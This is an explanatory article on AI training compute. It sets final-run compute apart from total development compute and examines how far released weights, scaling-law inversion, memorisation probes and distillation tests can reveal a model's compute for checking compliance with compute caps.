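# Final-run compute and total development compute in the forensic analysis of released AI models

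## What is the difference between the final training run and total development compute?

The final training run of an AI model is the computation that directly produced the weights its developer released. Total development compute is all the computation the developer spent on arriving at that model, including the final run. For a modern language model, the compute spent outside the final run is large. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, tests of ideas ahead of a final run, and the training of unreleased models. At the three companies they studied, final runs accounted for roughly a tenth to a quarter of spending on research compute.

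When people quote a figure for a model's compute, they often mean only the final training run. Epoch AI, the research group that published Denain and Wu's analysis, keeps a database of such figures. It counts the two main stages of training and leaves out secondary uses such as generating synthetic data.

### Weights, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which set the strength of the connections between the network's nodes, and people in the field use the two words almost interchangeably. During training, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that would have improved the prediction. A developer who releases the weights publishes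 the file of trained parameters, so anyone can download it and run the model.

All this comes down to multiplications and additions, and the unit for counting them is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. In a plain ("dense") network, a prediction takes about two FLOP per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much again. The sum is the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database:

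training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens the model trains on twice count twice. Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters on each token, so the rule counts only the active parameters.

The final training run covers two stages, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training has the model predict billions or trillions of tokens of general text and produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes several post-training techniques, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on a chosen set of examples. Reinforcement learning has the model produce answers, rewards the good ones and penalises the bad ones. The grades may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program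 passes its tests, or from a reward model, a separate model used only to score answers. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of the final run's compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Reinforcement learning has since raised the share of post-training.

### The making of one model

Hugging Face hosts open AI models and trains some of its own. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) documents in detail how the company developed SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from the choice of a design to the finished weights. The main run covered 11 trillion tokens, or about 2 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule above. Two of the usual steps, generating data and training a teacher model, are easier to see in other projects.

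The Hugging Face team started from a proven design, Meta's Llama, and ran a long series of ablations, which are experimental runs that change or remove one ingredient to measure its effect. Developers need them because intuition is unreliable. Scientific papers, for instance, look like excellent training material but can make a small model worse. The team's standard test trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip. Each such test used roughly 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, about a seven-hundredth of the main run, and the team ran more than a hundred ablations of various sizes. Other projects test their data in the same way. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a paper on Portuguese language models, describes an ablation with four 1.5-billion-parameter models that differed only in their mixture of training data, each trained with 4.14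 × 10^20 FLOP.

In Hugging Face's experience, developers can safely drop a change that hurts a small model, but they need a longer run to confirm one that helps. So its team also tested changes on the full 3-billion-parameter model, using 100 billion training tokens instead of the final run's 11 trillion. Answering every question with full-size tests was impractical for the developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, so they ran some of their ablations on a 3-billion-parameter stand-in. Experiments that prepare for a final run are often called derisking runs.

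Preparing training data also adds to development compute. Developers collect and filter text, and many also use synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Microsoft used a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to write training material for phi-4. Epoch AI puts that generation at about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget and calls the case relatively extreme. The generator may itself need training first. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes a pipeline that trains a generator with reinforcement learning, runs it to produce text and then pre-trains a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Training and running the generator took 19% of the total cost.

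A developer may also use distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model. With a good teacher, the student can gain more per FLOP than it would from ordinary pre-training. Meta trained the two smaller Llama 4 models this way, using a larger model called Behemoth as the teacher. The total development compute for such a student includes training the teacher and running it to produce outputs, as well as training the student. Distillation overlaps with synthetic data, since text that a teacher generates for a student counts as both.

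Failed runs also add to total development compute. Hugging Face had to restart SmolLM3's training after a trillion tokens because of a problem that appeared only at full scale. The recovery took seven days, three on 384 GPUs and four on 192. By the same rule of thumb, the team had used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to train weights that it threw away.

The run that produced the model occupied 384 GPUs for 30 days, including downtime. Hugging Face then put the model through what *SmolLM3* calls mid-training, which included training on another 100 billion tokens in two stages so that it could handle longer documents. Post-training turned it into a reasoning model, which can work through intermediate steps before it answers. All of this belongs to the final run. The ablations and debugging, which count only toward total development compute, took more than half as many GPU-hours as the main pre-training.

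### Three groups of compute

The computations in this story differ in how they relate to the weights that came out at the end.

| Group | What belongs to it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The final run | Pre-training and post-training of the released weights | SmolLM3's 11 trillion tokens, the extension to longer documents, post-training |
| Compute that feeds the weights | Training and running teachers, data generators and reward models | GPT-4o writing text for phi-4; Behemoth teaching the smaller Llama 4 models |
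| Compute that only informs decisions | Ablations, scaling tests, failed runs, unreleased models | SmolLM3's hundred-odd ablations; the trillion tokens before the restart |

A model's lineage compute is the final run plus the other compute that contributes to the weights. Outside compute is everything except the final run. Total development compute is the sum of all the rows.

The classification depends on what a computation did, regardless of the kind of run. An unreleased model's compute only informs decisions if its developer just studied the model's test scores, but it contributes to a successor's weights if the model later generates training data for that successor. When a developer rolls a troubled run back to a saved checkpoint and continues from there, only the compute used between the checkpoint and the rollback is wasted, and the rest counts towards the final run.

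Some compute contributes to more than one model. When two products share a base model, Denain and Wu count its pre-training once in their total for a company's final runs. It is harder to say how much of GPT-4o's training compute to attribute to phi-4, because OpenAI built GPT-4o for its own customers. General research raises a similar problem. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) want regulators to count everything a developer spends upstream of the finished system, because developers could game a narrower count. But they concede that no company's research divides cleanly among its models. A total for one model therefore always depends on some decisions about attribution. The final run requires far fewer of them, which is one reason people quote it.

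### FLOP, chip-hours and dollars

Evidence about compute arrives in different units. Technical papers tend to give FLOP, or the parameters and tokens from which a reader can calculate them. Engineers' logs give chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they were in use. Company accounts give money. Two formulas connect them:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

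dollars = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. It is always well below 1 because chips spend much of their time waiting for memory and each other. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

SmolLM3 shows how much a compute estimate depends on the assumed utilisation. Its main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. If the GPUs were H100s, as in the ablations, they could have performed about 10^24 FLOP at peak speed. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 2 × 10^23 FLOP, so utilisation was about 20%, including downtime. Someone who had only the GPU-hours and assumed the typical 30–50% would have overestimated the run's compute by a factor of 1.5 to 2.5.

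Converting FLOP to dollars adds another unknown, the price of a chip-hour. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation between 0.15 and 0.35 and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 an hour on H800s, a variant of the H100 with the same peak speed and slower connections. On those assumptions, a run of 10^24 FLOP could cost between about $1.2 million and $5.6 million. Estimates for reinforcement learning are even less certain. The model spends most of that stage generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently, and the utilisation Denain and Wu assume for it differs between the body of their article (0.05 to 0.20) and its appendix (0.01 to 0.10).

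The cost of a training run is sometimes easier to estimate than its compute in FLOP. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the training compute, so it estimated the cost of the final run directly, using 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

The final run's share of the total also depends on whether it is measured in dollars or FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs, crash and need debugging, so Denain and Wu expect research to get fewer FLOP per dollar than a final run does. If a company spends 10% of its research budget on final runs at a utilisation of 0.30 and the other 90% on work at 0.15, the final runs account for about 18% of the FLOP. A share of spending is therefore weak evidence about a share of FLOP unless the chips' utilisation is also known.

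Data can also make a model's cost a poor guide to its compute. Casper and colleagues point out that human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot. FLOPs are not uniform either. An H800 performs about 1.5 times as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Epoch AI's database does not adjust for the difference.

### Weight analysis and compute caps

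Weight analysis means inferring a model's origin and training from its released parameters and behaviour. An analyst with the file can count the parameters exactly, look for patterns in their values and test what the model can do. The FLOP rule also needs the number of training tokens, which is not in the file, so the analyst has to infer it.

A compute cap is a rule that prohibits training above a stated number of FLOP. Most existing rules that mention FLOP are milder. For example, the 10^23 FLOP threshold in the European Commission's *General FAQ* helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose and so falls under certain duties. Someone has to check compliance with a cap, and if the developer will not open its data centres or records, the released weights may be the best physical evidence available.

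Suppose a rule caps any single training run at 10^24 FLOP. A developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, keeps it private, and distils it into a student that it releases. The student's final run takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP and complies with the cap, but the teacher's run does not. If the developer instead trained no teacher and spent the 5 × 10^24 FLOP on thousands of ablations, each far below the limit, it would comply with the cap on single runs but violate the same cap on total development compute. In both cases, an inspector who estimated the released model's final run perfectly would get 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would not reveal the teacher or the ablations.

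## What can released weights show about the compute of the final run?

Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. An analyst can count a released model's parameters but has to infer the number of training tokens from how well the model performs, which is much less reliable. At best, this inference gives a lower bound on the compute of the final run, but only if the analyst knows how efficiently the developer could have trained.

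### Reading the parameters from the files

A released model usually comes as a set of weight files, which store the parameters as matrices, and a short configuration file, which lists the number of layers, their width and similar choices. Anyone with the weight files can count the parameters exactly. Without them, the count can be estimated from a description of the model, because a matrix that connects N inputs to M outputs holds N × M parameters. Epoch AI gives a formula of this kind for each common type of layer. From the published description of the original transformer, the 2017 translation model whose design most language models still follow, it calculates 210 million parameters. The developers reported 213 million.

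The factor of 6 is also accurate enough. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations layer by layer for six models with 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters. Their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's estimates.

A bigger mistake is possible with mixture-of-experts models. Their layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

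6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who put in all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too much. The hardware figures confirm which is right. Pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s, and at peak speed on 16-bit numbers those chips could have performed about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time. The correct count implies a utilisation of about 35%, which is typical of a large run. The wrong one would have needed chips running six times faster than their peak. (DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H800 handles faster, but even if all of it had been 8-bit, the wrong count would be at least three times the peak.)

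An analyst who has only the weights cannot run this check on GPU-hours. But the configuration file states how many experts each layer has and how many it uses per token, so the active parameters are as easy to count as the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a newer model that keeps the mixture-of-experts design and extends it to the first few layers, which were dense in DeepSeek-V3.

### Guessing the tokens from the size

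The crudest way to estimate the number of training tokens is to assume that the developer chose it in proportion to the number of parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models to find the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. They concluded that the two should grow together, at about 20 tokens per parameter. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, and did better on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that different ways of counting the parameters in the original experiments disagree by up to 15.2%, but that this barely changes the recommended ratio.

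An analyst can't infer training compute from parameter count alone. Gopher is four times the size of Chinchilla, but the two used nearly the same compute. A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but developers have other goals. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that many of them deliberately train small models far past this ratio because small models are cheap to run. The table applies the ratio to four models whose token counts are public.

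| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | FLOP by the 6 × rule | FLOP if one assumes 20 tokens per parameter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 | 5.0 × 10^23 | 9.4 × 10^24 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
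| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11 trillion | 3,700 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

Assuming 20 training tokens per active parameter gives a token count 19 times too high for Gopher, 20 times too low for DeepSeek-V3 and about 180 times too low for SmolLM3. Counting all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead gives 13.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the true figure, but the rule gives no reason to count them all. That change wouldn't help with SmolLM3, because all its parameters are active.

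### Inverting a scaling law

A better method measures how well the model predicts text. The standard measure is the loss, which is the average surprise of the model at the next token: it is low when the model gave the right token a high probability. Loss falls in a regular way as models grow and train for longer, and a formula that describes this is called a scaling law. The one in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper is

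L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having seen only D tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

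Developers use the formula forwards, to plan a run. An analyst can use it backwards. N comes from the file and L from running the model on sample text, so the only unknown is D:

D = (B / (L − E − A/N^α))^(1/β)

The expression L − E − A/N^α is the data term, the part of the loss that more training would remove. The exponent 1/β makes the estimate of D sensitive to errors in this term. Hoffmann and colleagues give β as 0.28, so the exponent is about 3.6, and a 10% error in the data term changes D by about 40%. The data term is also a small remainder, left after subtracting two quantities, one of them very large, from the loss, so a slight error in any of the three becomes a large relative error in the data term.

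Inverting two published fits to the same experiments shows how bad this gets. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate Hoffmann and colleagues' result by reconstructing 240 of the original data points from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitting the same formula.

| | E | A | α | B | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
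| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

Suppose an analyst measures a loss of 1.95 on a model with 70 billion parameters. With the first set of constants, the data term is 0.171 and the formula gives 0.73 trillion tokens, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. With the second set, the data term is 0.051 and the formula gives 4.0 trillion tokens, or 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 5, although both fits describe the same training runs.

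The second fit is better. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and a lead author of the original paper confirmed it. The original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, but two other methods in the same paper gave 20, and the refit gives about 20. They also found that rounding the constants causes large errors. In the example above, using the printed β of 0.28 instead of 0.2849, with everything else unchanged, raises the estimate from 0.73 to 1.2 trillion tokens.

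Even the better fit gives only a rough token estimate. If the measured loss is 1.97 instead of 1.95, a difference of 1%, the refit's estimate drops from 4.0 to 1.6 trillion tokens. The standard error on its E is 0.03, more than half of the data term in the example, though errors in the other constants partly offset this one because all the constants were fitted together. The experiments went up to about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, so applying the refit to a current model is an extrapolation.

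All of this assumes that the analyst's loss is comparable to the one in the formula, and it usually isn't. Loss depends heavily on the kind of text the model is predicting. On The Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, Chinchilla's loss ranges from 0.337 bits per byte on program code to 1.111 on mathematics exercises, while the gap between Chinchilla and Gopher on the collection's web text is only 0.024. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law on a private dataset, and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) would also change the loss per token. If the model saw the test text in training, its loss will be misleadingly low. Post-training also shifts a model's predictions away from ordinary text, so the method needs the base model, which developers don't always release.

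An analyst can avoid some of these problems by comparing the model with others whose training compute is public. Epoch AI does this with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute would produce the score of the model in question. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier. But the comparison works only between models that reach similar scores with similar compute, so for the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI compared them only with models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, or more efficient.

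Epoch AI's grades indicate how much precision to expect from compute estimates. When the developer reports the relevant details, Epoch has 90% confidence that its estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value. The factor rises to 10 when Epoch has to make further assumptions, and to 31 when it has to guess quantities such as the training time, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4.

### A lower bound, with a condition

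Inverting a scaling law gives the number of tokens that would have been enough to reach the measured loss if the developer had trained as well as the researchers who fitted the law. A developer who trained less well would have needed more, so the actual number may be different.

A poorly planned learning rate can hide compute in this way. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and developers plan to reduce it gradually over a run of a certain length. Hoffmann and colleagues found that if the planned length is more than about 25% longer than the actual run, the model ends up clearly worse for the same number of tokens. An analyst who inverted the scaling law would conclude from the worse loss that the developer had used fewer tokens. Using an older algorithm to adjust the parameters has a similar effect.

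Extra training can also leave almost no trace even in a run that goes well. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, doubling SmolLM3's training tokens would lower its loss by about 0.008, or 0.4%. They could read loss values off the original chart only to within about 0.01, and loss differs by far more than 0.008 between two kinds of text. So an analyst could not tell whether Hugging Face had used 2 × 10^23 or 4 × 10^23 FLOP. For small models with long training runs, the weights give practically no upper limit on the compute.

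The lower bound, by contrast, fails if the developer trained *more* efficiently than the analyst thinks possible, with better data, a better design or the outputs of a stronger model. This is a serious risk because training methods improve quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. A single change in recipe can deliver much of a year's gain. The paper calculates that moving from the older scaling law to Chinchilla's, which changes only the balance between parameters and tokens, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and about 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM.

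Other estimates are much higher. A December 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, put "catch-up" progress at 16–60× a year, meaning that the compute a later developer needs to match a capability someone else has already reached falls by that factor each year.

DeepSeek-V3's pre-training compute can serve as a baseline to show how these rates change a bound. An analyst who finds a newer model that performs just as well might ask how little compute could have produced it.

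| Assumed yearly gain | Least compute one year later | Least compute two years later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 16× | 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 60× | 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP | 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP |

After two years, the choice between 3× and 60× a year changes the bound by a factor of 400. The rates measure different things, and an analyst who wants a bound that holds should allow for the faster one. A developer who is catching up can reduce the compute of its final run by copying published recipes and training on text from stronger models. Part of the 16–60× therefore reflects compute that others used earlier, but it still lowers the compute of the final run, which is the quantity being bounded.

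The analyst also cannot know about methods that a company has kept secret. The best available remedy is to calibrate against the newest and most efficient models with public token counts, and to leave a generous margin for unpublished improvements.

### Estimating the size of closed models

When a developer sells access to a model without releasing its weights, outsiders do not even know its parameter count. Two methods from 2026 are designed to estimate it from what the model has memorised. They are relevant here because memorisation is also the most obvious place to look for signs of how long a model trained.

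Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from the idea that a model can't work out an obscure fact and has to store it. Earlier research suggests that a model stores about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts must have more parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and tested open models of known size on them. An easy question asks for the capital of Portugal, and a harder one asks when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91).

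Estimates of a model's size from its accuracy are imprecise. On the fitted line, a five-point difference in accuracy corresponds to a factor of two in size. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size, and the 90% interval was a factor of 3.2 in either direction. The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Only two of the open models in the calibration have more than a trillion parameters, so the real uncertainty for the largest models is even greater.

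Earlier versions of the estimates were much less cautious, and the first put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and published the results as *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, which gave many small models negative scores on the hard questions. The code raised every negative score for a difficulty level to zero, although Li's paper claimed that it did not. This inflated the scores of small models, which guess a lot. Without the adjustment, R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815. Benjamin and Lawrence also judged 131 of the questions ambiguous or wrong, often because two researchers or two places shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices, and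 do not offer 1.5 trillion as the true figure.

Li largely agreed. In a reply, he listed the results of other reasonable scoring choices, which put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" for now. R² doesn't help choose between the settings, because it measures the fit on open models, and the closed ones lie at or beyond the end of the fitted line. One setting gave an R² of 0.878 and 3.1 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5, and another gave 0.908 and 7.6 trillion.

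The current version drops 89 bad questions and the penalty for wrong answers, which removes the worst of this. Factors other than model size can still easily distort the estimates. Models that decline to answer score lower, and Li's estimates for successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He attributes this to more frequent refusals rather than smaller models. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro think before answering left its weights unchanged but raised its accuracy by 17 points, which on Li's slope would mean a model 12 times larger.

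*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from how well it has memorised famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nearly every developer trains on the Bible, *Hamlet* and the US Constitution, so differences in how well models have memorised them should mostly reflect size. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts and checked whether it produced the next word. He combined the results into a single score per model and fitted a curve from score to size on 19 dense open models. The fit had an R² of 0.95, and when he left out each model in turn, every prediction fell within a factor of two of the true size.

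For mixture-of-experts models he offers only lower bounds. On 16 open ones, every bound was correct, but the bounds ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, and nothing in the test results predicted how close a given bound would be. Outsiders don't know which closed models are mixture-of-experts, so he gives only lower bounds for all of them. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 has at least 111 billion parameters. Li's estimate of about 2.2 trillion is consistent with that, but together the two results don't narrow down the model's size much.

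Even a perfect estimate of a closed model's size from memorisation would not give its compute, because the FLOP rule needs active parameters and memorisation is a better guide to total parameters. Li found that total parameters predict the knowledge of mixture-of-experts models better than active ones do (R² of 0.67 against 0.41), which makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts. DeepSeek-V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, and the ratio varies from model to model.

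### Can memorisation reveal the training length?

No published method appears to recover the number of tokens in a large language model's pre-training from its weights. How much the model has memorised gives some indication of this number. Nikolić uses memorisation to estimate a model's size, and he warns that his score would measure training length instead if that length varied greatly between models of similar size. Because the size of a model with released weights is already known, his method might be reversed to estimate the number of tokens.

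The compute of the final run is probably hard to infer from what a model has memorised. Li cites a finding by Morris and colleagues that models memorise until they reach capacity, after which further training mostly improves their ability to generalise. A small model trained for a very long time would therefore look much like one trained for half as long. A commenter on Benjamin and Lawrence's post expected the same problem with small models distilled from a larger one, since they have no more room for facts than ordinary models of their size.

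Even if an analyst could tell how many times a certain text appeared in a model's training, converting that count into a total number of training tokens would require knowing the developer's data mixture. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, with 3.4 passes through Wikipedia but only 0.13 passes through its collection of program code. Other developers choose different proportions, and removing duplicate documents also changes the count. An analyst who had these details would probably have the token count too.

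### Reinforcement learning

The estimates so far cover pre-training, which took nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours. Extending the model to longer documents took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000, or 0.2%. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, and weights give even less information about it than about pre-training.

One reason is that the FLOP rule counts only the tokens the model trains on and leaves out the compute used to generate answers. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and training on it takes the usual 6. If a model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of answers and trains on all of them, this takes about 3.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 9% of the pre-training compute. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the answers for training, the total falls to about 10^23 FLOP,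 three quarters of it for generation. The total grows in proportion to the number of answers generated, but the weights don't record that number, and the rejected answers may not have changed the weights at all.

The tests described above don't detect this compute either. The scaling laws predict loss on ordinary text, whereas reinforcement learning trains for other goals, such as solving mathematics problems, and may even raise that loss. It also adds few facts. OpenAI's "Pro" models are stronger reasoners than their ordinary versions, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than one point higher than GPT-5.5 on Li's questions. Li thinks this is consistent with the Pro version relying on better post-training and longer thinking, with few additional stored facts.

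That leaves an analyst with the model's skills, such as its scores on hard mathematics or programming tests. High scores suggest that somebody used compute for reinforcement learning, but possibly on a different model. DeepSeek-V3's post-training included reasoning that its developers distilled from their DeepSeek-R1 series, and this took a small part of those 5,000 GPU-hours. A model gets much more guidance per token from copying good answers than from trying out its own and learning only which ones succeeded. Two models with the same reasoning scores could therefore have had very different amounts of reinforcement learning in their final runs, so a lower bound based on the scores has to assume the route that uses less compute.

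## Which earlier computations leave traces in the weights?

Compute that only helped a developer make decisions leaves no trace of its own in the released weights. Using a teacher model to write training text can leave a trace, and researchers can sometimes identify the teacher, but they cannot determine from the student model how much compute the teacher required.

### Two histories, one model

Suppose two developers train models with the same design and settings, the same text in the same order and the same random starting values. One found this recipe by running a thousand ablations, while the other copied it from a paper and ran none. If their chips do the arithmetic in the same way, both developers end up with the same weight file, so any test of the weights gives the same result for both. The number of ablations is therefore not statistically identifiable from the weights.

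Two real runs rarely match to the last digit, because large clusters add numbers in varying orders and round them differently. This doesn't help the analyst. As long as the experiments affect the weights only through the recipe, a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(experiments; weights) ≤ I(experiments; recipe)

The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The experiments affect the weights only through the recipe, so I(experiments; weights) cannot exceed I(experiments; recipe). An analyst with the weights can therefore learn no more about the experiments than someone with the full recipe.

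If a model's recipe has many unusual and well-tuned features, somebody probably ran experiments to find them, though not necessarily the developer. Denain and Wu list several ways a company can learn what works from its rivals, including publications, rumours and close study of a competitor's model. Hugging Face took SmolLM3's starting design from Meta, so some of the model's good design choices came from Meta's experiments.

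The argument assumes that the analyst has only the weights, because company accounts, chip logs and technical papers can all distinguish the two developers. It also assumes that nothing from the experiments, such as a trial model's weights or text it generated, went into the final model. If something did, the argument no longer rules out a trace.

### Ablations, failed runs and discarded models

Ablations are the clearest case of earlier computation that influences development decisions without directly affecting training. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) makes a similar distinction, calling a dependency on another model or dataset direct if it affected training and indirect if it only influenced decisions. The paper presents ModSleuth, a system that uses an AI agent to trace these dependencies. For four well-documented releases, including SmolLM3,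 ModSleuth found 1,654 dependencies that a second model could verify. Of these, 463 were indirect, and 360 of the indirect ones concerned evaluation or ablation. The real number is probably higher, because ModSleuth relied on papers, model descriptions and code, and developers do not document everything.

A failed run is also invisible in the released weights if the developer starts again from scratch. The trillion tokens that Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on before restarting affected the released model only through what the team learned from that run. The same is true of any training a developer discards by rolling back to an earlier checkpoint.

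Selection among finished models can hide even more compute. Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same recipe and different random starting values, then releases the best one. The other nine took 90% of the compute, but the released file is identical to what training that model alone would have produced. The only possible clue is an unusually good score. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and about one in sixteen single runs does at least as well. Even to notice this, the analyst would need to know the recipe's usual score, which takes repeated runs to measure.

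### Filters and reward models

A model can influence another model's weights without writing any of its training text. SmolLM3 trained on FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Hugging Face chose the pages by having Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate examples for educational value, then training a small classifier on the ratings to filter the rest. Hugging Face's model card for SmolLM3 does not name Llama as a source. An analyst would have little chance of detecting Llama's role from the weights, since the pages are ordinary web text and another filter could have chosen much the same ones.

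A reward model shapes the weights through the grades it gives, and a student might end up with recognisable preferences as a result. But the distillation tests described below look for a teacher's text, which a reward model need not supply. The known cases come from documents and server records. Adhikesaven and colleagues used three separate documents to establish that NVIDIA trained Nemotron-3-Super with a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of using Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a rubric, based on requests that reached Anthropic's servers.

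### Finding the teacher

Adhikesaven and colleagues write that synthetic data, like filtering, leaves "little or no trace in model parameters". One of them, Sewon Min, also worked on *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which found clear traces of synthetic data. That experiment studied supervised fine-tuning on a single teacher's answers as the last stage of training. A teacher's text is much easier to detect there than when a developer mixes it into trillions of tokens of pre-training data.

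Their method starts from the fact that a model finds text like its training data less surprising. They give the same questions to several candidate teachers and measure the student's loss on each teacher's answers. The loss alone is a poor guide, because some teachers write text that any model finds easy to predict. So they also measure the loss of a reference model, usually an earlier version of the student, and take the difference:

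score = loss of the reference model − loss of the student

The candidate with the highest average score is the likely teacher. The tester needs text from each candidate and token probabilities from the student and the reference, which can be computed from open weights.

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 student models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, most of them on about a thousand answers from one of three teachers, and kept the 19 that had improved. The method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all 19. The student's loss alone never identified the teacher when it was GPT-OSS-120B or Qwen3-8B. The method also identified the right teacher from ten candidates for seven published models openly distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

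These tests assume that one of the candidates was the teacher, but an inspector usually has to determine whether there was a teacher at all. To do this, Rawat and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest scores and calibrated a threshold for it on other students. They then removed the real teacher from the candidates and counted how often the test named a wrong one.

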